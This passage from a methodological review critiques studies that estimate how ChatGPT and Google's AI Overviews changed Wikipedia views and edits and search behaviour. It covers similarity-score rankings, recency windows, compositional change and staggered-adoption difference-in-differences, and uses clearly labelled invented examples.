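Article length may also confound the comparison. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and measured how similar the comments were to each other. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150, but with another it barely moved. They are mainly concerned with studies that track similarity over time while texts grow or shrink. Lyu and colleagues score each article only once, and Liu and Shu rated none of the five single-period studies that used commercial embedding services as at risk. A long Wikipedia article could still score differently from a short one for reasons unrelated to what ChatGPT knows. Lyu and colleagues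 control for length, but their control does not remove a difference in trend between long and short articles.

Another problem is that Lyu and colleagues don't give the date of the Wikipedia versions they scored, and OpenAI released the embedding model only in 2024. If they used versions from after the launch, ChatGPT may have influenced the sorting. An editor who pasted chatbot text into an article would have raised its score and could have moved it into the similar group. Bayer's review notes that "crucial" and "additionally", two words ChatGPT uses often, have become more common in Wikipedia articles. Ordinary editing could also change the score, and edits are one of the outcomes the study measures. Researchers can avoid these problems by scoring the text as it stood just before the launch, since Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article.

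### The line at the median

If the median score is 0.800, a cut at the median puts articles scoring 0.799 and 0.801 in different groups, and puts the second in the same group as an article scoring 0.95. How much this matters depends on how widely the scores are spread, which Lyu and colleagues don't report. In some data the scores are very close together. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) describes model answers with cosine similarities above 99% even though their word overlap with the reference answers was below 8%. When scores are that close, small incidental differences in wording can determine which group an article falls into.

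Putting articles in the wrong group usually makes the estimated effect too small. Suppose ChatGPT reduces views of replaceable articles by 10% and doesn't affect the others, and a fifth of the articles in each group belong in the other one. The similar group then loses 8% of its views and the dissimilar group 2%, so the study finds a difference of 6 percentage points instead of 10. This holds only if the misplacement is unrelated to the articles' own trends. A researcher could reduce the problem by comparing only the top and bottom thirds of articles by similarity score, or by using the score itself instead of two groups.

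Which articles count as reproducible also depends on the model. A later model, with newer training data or web search, could write a good article about a film missing from GPT-3.5's training data. GPT-3.5 is the right choice for 2023 because it is the model most users had, but its ranking of articles becomes less relevant each year. Splitting at the median also puts half the articles in the comparison group, even if a chatbot could replace every article.

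### If dissimilar articles change too

Lyu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT does not affect dissimilar articles, because it is less able to reproduce them. If it does affect them, the estimate measures the difference between its effects on similar and dissimilar articles, which can be negative even when activity on similar articles does not fall. Lyu and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT making Wikipedia's contributors more productive. If editors used the time they saved to improve dissimilar articles, the study would show a relative fall in edits to similar ones.

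Links between articles create a different problem. Someone who asks ChatGPT about France instead of opening Wikipedia's article on France won't click through to the article on a French village. The village article loses a reader even if ChatGPT can't reproduce it. The estimate subtracts that loss, although ChatGPT caused it.

### Other ways to rank exposure

Ibrahim and Zaki used human judgement to sort 157 Reddit communities into four groups, based on what a satisfying reply would look like, before calculating any outcomes. Six communities later failed their data checks. Of the rest, 26 are informational communities, such as r/legaladvice, where the reply is a fact or a procedure. Another 29, such as r/GriefSupport, offer support that matters because it comes from a person, and six exist for idle curiosity. The comparison group is 90 hobby communities, where people mostly post projects and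 photos.

This approach considers what people need, which a similarity score leaves out, and it doesn't depend on an embedding model. But other judges might sort the communities differently, and each community gets a single label even though its members may have different needs. Members of r/houseplants presumably also ask why their leaves are turning yellow, a question ChatGPT can answer.

Burtch and colleagues estimated how much public material a model could have learned from on each Stack Overflow topic. They counted the public GitHub projects that used each language or framework and the subscribers to the matching Reddit communities. Topics with more of both tended to lose more questions, though they call the correlation "rough". Python and SQL were among the most affected topics, while Docker and Amazon Web Services, where answers often depend on a company's own systems, were relatively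 unaffected. However, these counts also track popularity, and popular topics may attract more beginners, who might have left for other reasons.

A more direct method is to test the chatbot on the questions people ask. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares the reliability of users' answers to past Stack Overflow questions with that of answers from ChatGPT and another model, LLaMA-2. It then examines how often people posted about topics that were difficult for the models, before and after ChatGPT's release. Difficulty seems to matter on that site, since *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports that simpler questions, and those of middling or low quality, were more likely to disappear. Testing the chatbot this way is harder for Wikipedia because page views don't record what the reader wanted to know.

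Blank, Schubert and Zhang graded whole websites instead of dividing them in two.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses the browsing records of more than 200,000 US households. A language model listed five main activities for each site, then judged how many of them ChatGPT could perform or assist with. That number is the site's score. Facebook scored 0, YouTube 1, Google 3, Reddit 4 and Wikipedia 5.

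Blank and colleagues also checked their measure against behaviour. They calculated the share of each household's 2021 browsing time that went to sites scoring 4 or 5. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024, when 16.3% of all households had used it. This is good evidence that the scores capture how useful ChatGPT is to people, but weaker evidence of substitution, because the scores also count activities that ChatGPT only assists with. The measure also can't distinguish between Wikipedia articles, because all of Wikipedia gets one score.

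Labour economists use a stricter definition. As *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains, the best-known scores for occupations count a task as exposed if a language model at least halves the time it takes without lowering quality. A researcher could apply the same test to looking something up. Like the Wikipedia ranking, though, these scores only describe what a 2023 model could do.

A researcher can also avoid ranking articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares the English article on a subject with the German or French article on the same subject, so differences between subjects largely cancel out. This comparison requires an AI product that reached English readers first, as Google's AI Overviews did.

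### How to check a ranking

A user test would measure substitutability most directly. Researchers could take a few hundred articles across the range of scores and collect the questions that lead people to read them. They could then have volunteers ask GPT-3.5 those questions and record who got a correct answer, who was satisfied and who still wanted to open Wikipedia. If volunteers were no more willing to skip Wikipedia for high-scoring articles than for low-scoring ones, the score would not be measuring substitutability.

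To test the claim about mastery, experts could grade the chatbot's articles for accuracy and completeness without knowing each article's source or score. The sample has to include both good and bad articles. For *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), four researchers rated how well 20 AI-rewritten texts preserved the meaning of the originals, and the average was 2.97 out of 3. This supports the claim that the rewrites kept their meaning, but the ratings varied too little to show whether a higher cosine similarity goes with a better rewrite.

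Researchers could use a later model to test whether the score captures what a chatbot can replace. They could score the same articles with GPT-3.5 and the newer model, and pick out those that only the newer one reproduces well. If the score is valid, views of these articles, relative to views of articles neither model can reproduce, should stay steady after November 2022 and begin to fall once the newer model reaches the public. If they were already falling in early 2023, something else about the articles is probably responsible. The test would work best with a model that became widely available well before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024.

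## Restricting the comparison to recently created articles

After sorting articles by similarity score, a researcher must decide which months of each article's life to count. This matters because many new articles get a burst of views that soon fades. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, studied Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. In 73% of cases, views peaked less than five days after the article's creation, then fell exponentially.

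Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, found a similar pattern for earthquakes, deaths of notable people, mass murders and terrorist attacks. With their typical values filled in, the views $t$ days after the peak, as a share of the views at the peak, are roughly

$$S(t) = C_1 e^{-0.4t} + C_2 t^{-0.3}$$

The first term halves about every two days, and the second term becomes larger after 10 or 11 days. Views then fall slowly, with the second term losing about 40% between day 30 and day 180.

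Volunteers also tend to create articles when a subject is already in the news. *The production of information in the attention economy* (Ciampaglia, Flammini and Menczer, 2015) covers 93,491 articles created in 2012 and reports that bursts of traffic to related pages came before the new article more often than after it. Articles created within about three days of the peak in that traffic drew the most readers.

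A researcher who followed articles from 2022 into 2023 would therefore see a large fall in views even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The double subtraction would remove that fall only if views of similar and dissimilar articles fell by the same amount.

### The recency window

Lyu and colleagues deal with this by holding the range of article ages constant. They count an article's activity in month $t$ only if a volunteer created the article at most $T$ months earlier, where $T$ is the recency window. With $T = 6$, an article created in March 2022 counts from March to September 2022 and then drops out, even if it is still popular. An article created in October 2022 counts until April 2023. Every month of data then covers articles zero to six months old, so the sample does not get older during the study.

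Restricting the comparison to recently created articles has an advantage over following a fixed list. New articles may also be well suited to detecting substitution, because nobody has yet formed a habit of visiting them.

For each value of $T$, Lyu and colleagues fit this regression, here for views:

$$\text{Views}_{at} = \gamma_1 s_T(a) + \gamma_2\,\text{Post}_t + \beta\,\big(s_T(a) \times \text{Post}_t\big) + \delta_l\,\text{length}(a) + \theta_{c(a)} + \delta_t\,t + \varepsilon_{at}$$

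Here $s_T(a)$ equals one if article $a$ is similar and zero if it is dissimilar, and $\text{Post}_t$ and $\beta$ have the same roles as in the standard regression. $\theta_{c(a)}$ is a constant for the month in which the article appeared, and $\delta_t\,t$ is a straight-line trend that both groups share. Lyu and colleagues also winsorize the counts at 5%, replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones, so that a few sensational articles don't determine the result.

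The regression has a constant for each group, $\gamma_1$, rather than one for each article as in a standard difference-in-differences regression. So it doesn't remove lasting differences between individual articles.

Lyu and colleagues can also give more weight to observations from when an article is older. Each observation is weighted by $\alpha^{T-\text{age}}$, where age is the article's age in months. If $\alpha = 1$, all observations count equally. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $T = 24$, an article's activity at 24 months has a weight of 1, and its activity in the month it was created has a weight of $0.8^{24}$, or about 0.005. With the same number of observations at each age, about two-thirds of the total weight would fall on ages 20 to 24 months. The estimate for each $T$ then mainly describes articles close to that age, instead of averaging over all younger ones.

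The median score that separates similar from dissimilar articles also changes with $T$. A longer window includes older articles, whose subjects GPT-3.5 can probably describe more accurately, so the median is likely to rise. Estimates at different values of $T$ can therefore differ because the articles differ in age or because the median dividing the groups has changed.

### The estimates

The data run from December 2021 to November 2023, a year on each side of the launch. With $T = 6$ and equal weights there are 6,060 observations, each one article in one month. The estimate for views is −29,013 a month with a standard error of 6,904, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −42,500 to −15,500. Lyu and colleagues don't report average views, so the percentage effect is unclear. The estimate for edits is −6.9 a month with a standard error of 3.7, which is significant at the 10% level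 but not at the usual 5%.

They then ran the regression for every $T$ from 1 to 24 with $\alpha = 0.8$. The estimate for views is negative and statistically significant at every value except $T = 1$. The estimates for edits are mostly close to zero. They suggest, but do not clearly establish, a fall among articles less than about 10 months old, and none is significant beyond that age.

The estimated loss of views also gets smaller as $T$ grows. The regression measures the loss as a number of views, and older articles have fewer views to lose, so the smaller estimate doesn't show that their readers are less willing to use a chatbot. If an article's views have already fallen by 40%, a chatbot that reduces them by a tenth removes 40% fewer views than it would have at the start.

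In The Signpost, Bayer describes the variation in $T$ as "a kind of robustness check". It shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of age limit. But the 24 regressions share much of their data, so they don't confirm the result independently. Every observation in the regression for $T = 6$ is also in all the later ones. Even with the weights, about three-quarters of the total weight at $T = 7$ falls on observations from the regression for $T = 6$. If an unusual run of popular films distorted one estimate, it would distort the neighbouring estimates as well.

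The standard errors are probably too small. Lyu and colleagues' confidence intervals for the 24 estimates use the HC1 correction, which allows for unequal variance but treats each month of an article's life as an independent observation. At $T = 6$, each article can contribute up to seven months. If the errors in any two of those months had a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error would be about twice as large. The estimate for views would then be 2.1 standard errors from zero instead of 4.2, and the estimate for edits would be well within the range expected by chance.

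### Whether similar articles declined

Lyu and colleagues write that similar articles had "a greater decline" in editing and viewership than dissimilar ones. In its account, Columbia Business School makes the stronger claim that readership of similar articles "declined noticeably".

The chart for $T = 6$ plots residuals, the views left after adjusting for length, creation month and the shared trend. The residuals of similar articles hardly change after the launch, while those of dissimilar articles start lower, rise, and at times overtake them. Edits also change little for similar articles and increase for dissimilar ones. The negative estimate therefore comes mainly from a rise in the comparison group rather than a fall among similar articles.

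That could still be a loss caused by ChatGPT. Under parallel trends, similar articles would have gained as many readers as dissimilar ones did, and ChatGPT prevented the gain. But this assumes that whatever raised readership of dissimilar articles would have affected similar ones equally. The effect would have been easier to attribute to a chatbot if readership had fallen in both groups, and fallen more for similar articles.

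The estimate supports a fall in views of similar articles relative to dissimilar ones, and *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) carefully describes it as a decrease "compared to pages with dissimilar outputs". The chart also doesn't establish that readership of similar articles held steady, because flat residuals mean falling views if the shared trend slopes down.

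### Different articles before and after

The window keeps the articles' ages constant by continually replacing older articles with newer ones. At $T = 6$, only articles created between about June and November 2022 can appear both before and after the launch. An article from May 2022 drops out at the end of November, and one from December 2022 has no months before the launch. If equal numbers of eligible articles were created each month, the articles that appear on both sides would supply only a quarter of the observations. The rest of the comparison is between different sets of articles before and after the launch.

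Restricting the comparison to recently created articles requires an assumption that a study of the same articles over time would not need. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, call it "no compositional changes", meaning that the units observed after the event must come from the same population as those observed before. Their example is a study of how Napster, an early music-sharing service, affected record sales. The first internet users were younger, richer and better educated than those who came later, so average spending on music among internet users would have fallen as the internet spread. A researcher who ignored this change would have blamed too much of the fall on Napster.

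New Wikipedia articles change in the same way, because they follow the news. In the invented example below, ChatGPT has no effect on page views. A new article always gets 300,000 views a month if it is about a film, 200,000 if it is about a sports event, and 100,000 if it is about someone who has just died.

| | Films | Deaths | Sports events | Average monthly views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, before launch | 20% | 60% | 20% | 160,000 |
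| Similar, after launch | 20% | 60% | 20% | 160,000 |
| Dissimilar, before launch | 10% | 65% | 25% | 145,000 |
| Dissimilar, after launch | 25% | 50% | 25% | 175,000 |

The similar group's average doesn't change and the dissimilar group's rises by 30,000, so the estimated effect is −30,000 views a month. This is about the size of the published estimate, and the two averages move as they do in the published chart. The whole effect comes from 15 in every 100 dissimilar articles being about films instead of deaths. The constants for creation month don't correct for this, because they remove only changes that both groups share.

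The example doesn't show that this happened, but the subjects people read about did change between the two years. According to The Signpost, the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer, the war in Ukraine, the men's football World Cup and deaths dominated the list of most-viewed articles in 2022, along with the usual films and television. *Wikipedia’s most-viewed articles in 2023 reflect the public’s new-found obsession with AI* (Grantham-Philips, 2023) reports that the 2023 top 25 included four cricket articles, the first to appear there since the list began in 2015. These lists include many old articles, so they don't measure the mix of subjects in Lyu and colleagues' sample.

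The article about ChatGPT was the most viewed of 2023, with 49 million views by late November. GPT-3.5's training data ended more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so the article probably belongs to the dissimilar group. In that case, its traffic raised the comparison group's views, and the regression counted that increase as a relative loss for similar articles. Winsorizing limits the effect of any one article, but it would do less to limit the combined effect of many new articles about AI.

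### Subjects newer than the chatbot's training data

GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, but at $T = 6$ every article in the post-launch half dates from June 2022 or later. None of them can have been in the training data, so a high similarity score is weaker evidence that the model had mastered the topic. The same problem affects every window up to $T = 14$.

A language model could still know the subject of a new article, since the article may be about something old. For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2024) collected 818 Wikipedia articles created after September 2021. They used GPT-4 to sort the articles, and it classified only 256 as mostly about events after that date. Some of the others were new English articles about films made decades earlier.

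Kenneweg and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 with the same cutoff date as GPT-3.5. Its answers scored 3.59 out of 5 for truthfulness on random articles, 2.62 on articles created after the cutoff and 2.48 on articles mostly about later events. New articles were evidently harder for the model, but not impossible. These articles were chosen at random, but Lyu and colleagues' articles all reached the monthly top 1,000, and a new article seldom becomes that popular unless its subject is in the news.

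When the subject itself is new, a model can get the form of an article right but little of its content. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on 100 heavily edited articles too recent for the models' training data. Given only the topic, GPT-3.5 wrote outlines that scored 80% for coverage of the real articles' headings, on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning, but included only 32% of the people, places and other names in those headings. Full articles by the stronger GPT-4, also given only the topic, contained 5% of the names in the real ones.

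An article about a new film nearly always has sections on the plot, cast, release and reception, and GPT-3.5 can write those sections about a film that isn't in its training data. A high score on a post-cutoff subject may therefore reflect the subject's predictable format. Someone who asked GPT-3.5 who won a tournament in 2023 would still need Wikipedia or another source for the answer.

If the similar articles are mostly new pages on old subjects, GPT-3.5 could have replaced some of them, but the study is then comparing old subjects with new ones, and their readership can change for many other reasons. If the similar articles are mostly about new subjects and follow a standard format, substitution is a poor explanation for their relative loss of readers. Lyu and colleagues could show which case is closer to the facts by reporting how many articles in each group are about events after September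 2021.

### Selection by later popularity

Articles can enter the pool because of their popularity after the launch, so ChatGPT could affect which articles the study includes as well as how many views they get. Suppose three similar articles would have had 500,000, 400,000 and 310,000 views in their best month without ChatGPT, and reaching the top 1,000 takes 300,000. If ChatGPT removes a tenth of their views, they get 450,000, 360,000 and 279,000, and the third never enters the pool. The remaining two average 405,000 views, slightly more than the 403,000 that all three would have averaged without ChatGPT, so the average doesn't show the loss.

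The end date of the pool, November 2023, creates a bias that can go the other way. An article created in January 2022 could qualify by becoming popular at any time in the following 22 months, while one created in October 2023 had to become popular almost immediately. The pool therefore includes articles from the early months about films that were still a year from release, which had few readers in their first six months. It excludes similar articles from the last months because they became popular after November 2023. This selection effect alone raises the average views of young articles towards the end of the study.

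The constants for creation month remove only the part of that rise that both groups share. But GPT-3.5's training data would contain little about an unreleased film, so such films may be more common among dissimilar articles. The average for dissimilar articles would then rise more, and the regression would show a loss among similar articles even if no readers had turned away from them.

Controlling for article length raises a related problem, because length may itself respond to ChatGPT. Lyu and colleagues use one length for each article and control for it in every month, but an article with fewer readers probably attracts fewer people to expand it. If ChatGPT reduces an article's views by 10,000 and leaves it 1,000 words shorter, and articles generally gain 4,000 views for each extra 1,000 words, the regression attributes 4,000 of the lost views to length and only 6,000 to ChatGPT. Editors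 who use ChatGPT to write longer articles would distort the estimate in another way. Researchers can avoid both problems by measuring length at a fixed early age, before the launch, or by leaving it out.

### Better comparisons of new articles

The simplest fix is to choose the pool using only views from before December 2022, so that ChatGPT can't influence which articles enter. But the pool then contains no articles created after the launch, so with $T = 6$ the data end in May 2023. Articles chosen for one very popular month also tend to get fewer views afterwards, and views may decline at different rates in the two groups. To also study articles from 2023, a researcher could draw a random sample of all new articles, popular or not, but the counts would be noisier.

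Researchers can handle a change in subjects if they record what each article is about. In the invented example, the double subtraction gives zero for films, deaths and sports events separately, so any average of the three is also zero. Sant'Anna and Xu develop estimators that work this way, and a test that compares the result with one that assumes a constant mix. A large difference is evidence that the mix matters. Their estimators lose some precision and can't correct for unrecorded traits. Adding subject labels to a more conventional method may not be enough, because *Good Controls Gone Bad* (2024) proves that a standard regression adjustment is generally biased when the mix changes between periods.

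Article fixed effects would control for more, because they also remove lasting differences between articles that nobody recorded. The estimated change in views would then come only from articles with data from both before and after the launch. But each of those articles is older after the launch than before it, so the decline in views with age, which the recency window was meant to deal with, would affect the estimate again. If similar articles lose their early readers faster than dissimilar ones, the estimated effect of ChatGPT will include that difference.

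Articles created earlier, measured at the same age, can show how much fading to expect. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) matches articles created with WikiVault, a language-model tool on Korean Wikipedia, to similar ones created without it, and compares them at the same age, week by week from creation. The WikiVault articles were 1.9 percentage points less likely to receive a human edit in their first week, and later differences were small and inconsistent.

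To study ChatGPT, a researcher could track views of articles created from June to November 2022 before and after the launch, and track articles created in the same months of 2021 over the same period a year earlier. If similar articles from 2022 lost 60,000 monthly views between autumn and winter and dissimilar ones lost 40,000, the ordinary estimate would be −20,000. If the losses a year earlier were 55,000 and 40,000, then 15,000 of that gap reflects the normal decline in views, and the estimated effect of ChatGPT is −5,000. Wikipedia's page-view data go back to July 2015, so the researcher could also check how much the gap varies between other years.

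GPT-3.5's training data may include the articles from the summer of 2021, which would raise their similarity scores compared with those of the 2022 articles. Scoring both years with a model whose training ended before June 2021 would avoid this bias, but the scores would less accurately reflect what users could get from ChatGPT in 2023.

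## Comparing places and people that AI reached at different times

Readership of different subjects changes for different reasons, which is a problem for any comparison between sets of articles. A researcher can avoid it by comparing how much two groups read the same article on the same date, when one group has an AI tool and the other doesn't have it yet. If a volcano erupts in July, both groups look it up, so the eruption's effect mostly cancels out. Researchers can also compare individuals this way, such as someone who starts using a chatbot in March and a similar person who starts in October.

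ChatGPT's launch offers few comparisons of this kind, but Google introduced AI Overviews country by country, and people took up chatbots in different weeks.

### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024 and began doing the same in the European Union in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the months in between to compare search-engine visits to an English Wikipedia article with those to the German article on the same subject. They then repeat the comparison with French. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes the number of these visits to each article every month. Google has about 90% of the search market, so most of these visits come from Google.

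The averages below are from the August 2026 version of their paper.

| Pair | Edition | Monthly referrals per article, Dec 2023–Apr 2024 | May–Dec 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| English–German | German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English–French | English | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| English–French | French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Referrals fell in every edition, so a simple before-and-after comparison would blame AI Overviews for a loss of almost 16%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan instead fit a Poisson (PPML) model:

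$$E[R_{ilm}] = \exp\big(\alpha_{il} + \delta_m + \beta\,(\text{English}_l \times \text{Post}_m)\big)$$

Here $R_{ilm}$ is the number of referrals to article $i$ in language $l$ in month $m$. The model assumes that referrals to both editions would have changed by the same percentage without AI Overviews, so it uses division instead of the standard method's subtraction. Referrals fell to 84.30% of their earlier level for English articles and to 89.16% for German ones. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.9455, a relative fall of 5.45%. The same calculation with French gives a fall of 4.82%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

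The samples contain 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs. An article qualified only if it had at least 10 search referrals in both languages in each of the five months before the launch, because Wikimedia doesn't publish smaller counts. AI Overviews can't have influenced which articles qualified, whereas ChatGPT could have influenced which articles entered Lyu and colleagues' sample. The condition limits the result to subjects that people look up in both languages, which excludes, for example, most American high schools.

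### Language as a stand-in for country

Wikimedia's referral data include the language of the article but not the reader's country. Language is a good proxy for country in the comparison group, since about 77% of German Wikipedia's traffic comes from Germany and about 77% of French Wikipedia's comes from France. It is a much weaker proxy for the English edition, which gets only about 40% of its traffic from the United States.

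If American readers supplied 40% of the referrals and were the only ones affected by AI Overviews, an overall fall of 5.45% would mean a fall of about 14% among Americans. The true figure is probably lower, because Google extended AI Overviews to many other countries during 2024, so some readers elsewhere had them by the end of the year. Similarly, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan rejected Spanish as a main comparison because many people in the United States read it.

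Mixing exposed and unexposed readers makes the estimate smaller than the effect on exposed readers. Other differences between the editions could bias the estimate in either direction. The five months before the launch are winter and spring, and most of the eight months after it are summer and autumn. If Wikipedia use normally falls by a larger percentage in summer among English-speaking readers than among Germans, the estimated effect of AI Overviews includes that difference.

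### How 15% became 5%

The April 2026 version of the same paper reported a fall of about 15%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan then changed nearly every part of the design.

| Choice | April 2026 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All page views | Referrals from search engines |
| Comparison editions | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, pooled | German and French, separately |
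| Articles | 52,262 from lists of the most-viewed pages | About 500,000 matched pairs |
| Start of the effect | 22 March 2024, when Google began testing | May 2024, the US launch |
| Period | 28 October 2023 to 14 August 2024 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Unit of time | Day | Month |
| Model | Additive | Proportional |

Some of these changes can't explain the smaller estimate. In the April version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tried leaving out the test period and starting the effect on 15 May, and the estimated loss rose from 221 to 244 daily views per article. They estimated a fall of 14.8% from weekly totals, almost the same as from daily totals.

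Measuring search referrals instead of all visits should, if anything, have raised the estimated percentage loss. AI Overviews appear on search pages, so they directly affect visits that come from search. According to industry reports, those visits make up 70–80% of Wikipedia's traffic, so a 5% loss of search referrals is a loss of roughly 4% of all visits.

The new sample may have lowered the estimated loss by adding hundreds of thousands of less popular articles. In the April data, the estimated loss was larger, at about 20%, among 5,187 articles that were very popular both in English and in another language.

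The change of model alone can explain the whole drop. An additive model assumes that an English article and its counterpart would have lost the same number of views, although the English one has far more. With a proportional model, the April data give a fall of 3.5% instead of 15%. The referral data in the August version are just as sensitive, in the opposite direction. English articles lost 663 monthly referrals and German ones lost 68, so an additive model would give a fall of 595, or 14% of the English average. Equal percentage losses are the more believable assumption when one edition has almost seven times the traffic of the other.

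The choice of language matters about as much. In the August version, English referrals fell by 16.53% relative to Japanese ones. Together with the German result, this implies that Japanese referrals rose by about 13% relative to German ones, allowing for some difference in the articles compared. AI Overviews can't easily explain that rise, because Japanese readers got them before German readers did, which should have reduced Japanese referrals. The Japanese and German editions are both supposed to show what would have happened without AI Overviews, but they moved apart by more than twice the estimated effect.

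Language may not be the only cause of the 16.53%, since the April estimate of 3.5% came from a pool that included Japanese. The new outcome, articles or dates could also have contributed.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan prefer the German and French editions because earlier research found that people in Germany, France and the United States look for information online in similar ways. This is sensible, but similar habits don't guarantee similar trends. Readers of the two editions also share holidays, time zones and much of their news, so agreement between these editions is less reassuring than agreement between two unrelated ones.

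### Google's objection

*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure. In response to earlier studies, Google wrote that total unpaid clicks from search to websites had held steady year over year, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. It also wrote that more of these were "quality clicks", after which the reader doesn't go straight back to the search page, and that critical studies used flawed methods.

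A steady total is compatible with the Wikipedia estimate, because other sites could have gained what Wikipedia lost. The point about quality is more relevant, because a referral counts the same whether the reader stays for ten minutes or two seconds. If AI Overviews mainly replaced short visits, a 5% fall in referrals overstates how much reading Wikipedia lost.

### People who took up chatbots at different times

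Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed people instead of articles, using desktop browsing records for 2022 and 2023 from the research company Comscore. A household counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks in which it used a chatbot. Of the households that were online regularly throughout the year, 2,041 met this definition. Each week, the households that had not yet adopted served as the comparison group.

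This design estimates the effect of using a chatbot rather than just having access to one, so non-users don't dilute the result. But people choose when to adopt. Someone who starts a degree may begin using ChatGPT and searching the web more in the same month, without either causing the other. Padilla and colleagues excluded households that never adopted, since those may differ most from adopters. They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, which a chatbot could not replace in 2023. They still assume that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends without chatbots.

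From the 20th week after adoption, households made an estimated 7.1 fewer searches a week (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 14.0), a 22% fall from the pre-adoption average of 32.7. Searches containing a question word fell by a third, while searches for just the name of a website, such as "reddit", did not clearly decline. This is consistent with households using chatbots in place of some searches, because chatbots at the time could answer questions but seldom gave links.

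In the first three weeks, by contrast, adopters made 18 more searches a week. Padilla and colleagues attribute this mainly to their definition of adoption, which requires three consecutive weeks of use and so selects periods when people are busy online. The size of the increase shows how closely the timing of adoption is tied to other activity.

Padilla and colleagues argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the later fall, because a hidden cause would have to coincide with adoption and then have no effect for about five months. The academic year could produce this pattern. A student who adopted in February 2023 reached the 20th week after adoption around the end of June, when there is little coursework to search for. If students were more common among early adopters than late ones, the estimate would partly reflect their summer break. Adjusting for email and shopping would remove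 only some of this effect.

The estimates for individual sites are very imprecise. Padilla and colleagues found no significant effect on Wikipedia, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 88% to a rise of 72%, so their result is compatible with both no loss and the losses other researchers report. The estimated fall for Stack Overflow, based on 287 households, is 0.65 page requests a week from an average of 0.94, and is significant only at the 10% level. Chatbot use also grew after 2023. UCLA Anderson Review notes that in 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported a fall of roughly 8% in human page views over a year and blamed generative AI and social media.

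The percentages also need care because they are relative to average use before adoption. For online learning platforms, the estimated loss is 124 page requests a week, but the average before adoption was 56. Households can't make a negative number of requests, so the households in this estimate would have had to average at least 124 without chatbots. This may be partly because late adopters count most in the average of 56, since they spent more weeks in the data before adopting. Only households that adopted by about early June can be observed 20 weeks later, and they may have used learning sites much more than late adopters did. The 22% fall in searches relies on the same kind of average.

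### Why an ordinary regression can get the sign wrong

When people adopt at different times, the usual regression with fixed effects for each person and each date can produce a misleading estimate even if parallel trends holds. In the invented example below, both people would make 30 searches a week without a chatbot. Using a chatbot reduces searches by 2 in the first period and by 10 in the second.

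| Weekly searches | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (from period 2) | 30 | 28 | 20 |
| Late adopter (from period 3) | 30 | 30 | 28 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopter's searches fall by 2 and the late adopter's don't change, so the estimate is −2, which is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter's searches fall by 2, but the regression compares this with the early adopter's fall of 8, so the estimate is −2 minus −8, or +6. The regression weights the two comparisons equally, so its estimate of the average effect is +2, although both people searched less because of the chatbot.

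The error comes from using someone who has already adopted as the comparison. It arises when the effect changes over time, as one would expect while people are still learning what a chatbot can do. A method published by Callaway and Sant'Anna in 2021, which Padilla and colleagues use, avoids such comparisons. For households that adopted in week $g$, the effect in a later week $t$ is

$$ATT_{g,t} = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{adopted in week } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{not adopted by week } t]$$

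This is the ordinary double subtraction, with the week before adoption as the starting point and only people who have not yet adopted as the comparison. The researcher repeats it for every adoption week and every calendar week, then averages the results by time since adoption. In the example, the method gives −2 for period 2 but no estimate for period 3, because everyone has adopted by then. If the example included a third person who made 30 searches a week until adopting in period 4, that person could serve as the comparison, and the method would correctly give −10 for the early adopter and −2 for the late one.

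Having fewer valid comparisons makes the estimates less precise. Padilla and colleagues estimated 2,448 separate effects from 2,041 households, and the long-run estimates depend on a shrinking number of people who had not yet adopted. An ordinary fixed-effects regression gave broadly similar results, so the bias was probably small in their data. The method doesn't correct for self-selection, because people still choose when to adopt.

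Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan don't need this correction for their main comparisons. They treat the English edition as exposed from a single date, and Google did not make AI Overviews standard in Germany or France until after their data end.

### Blocking a chatbot

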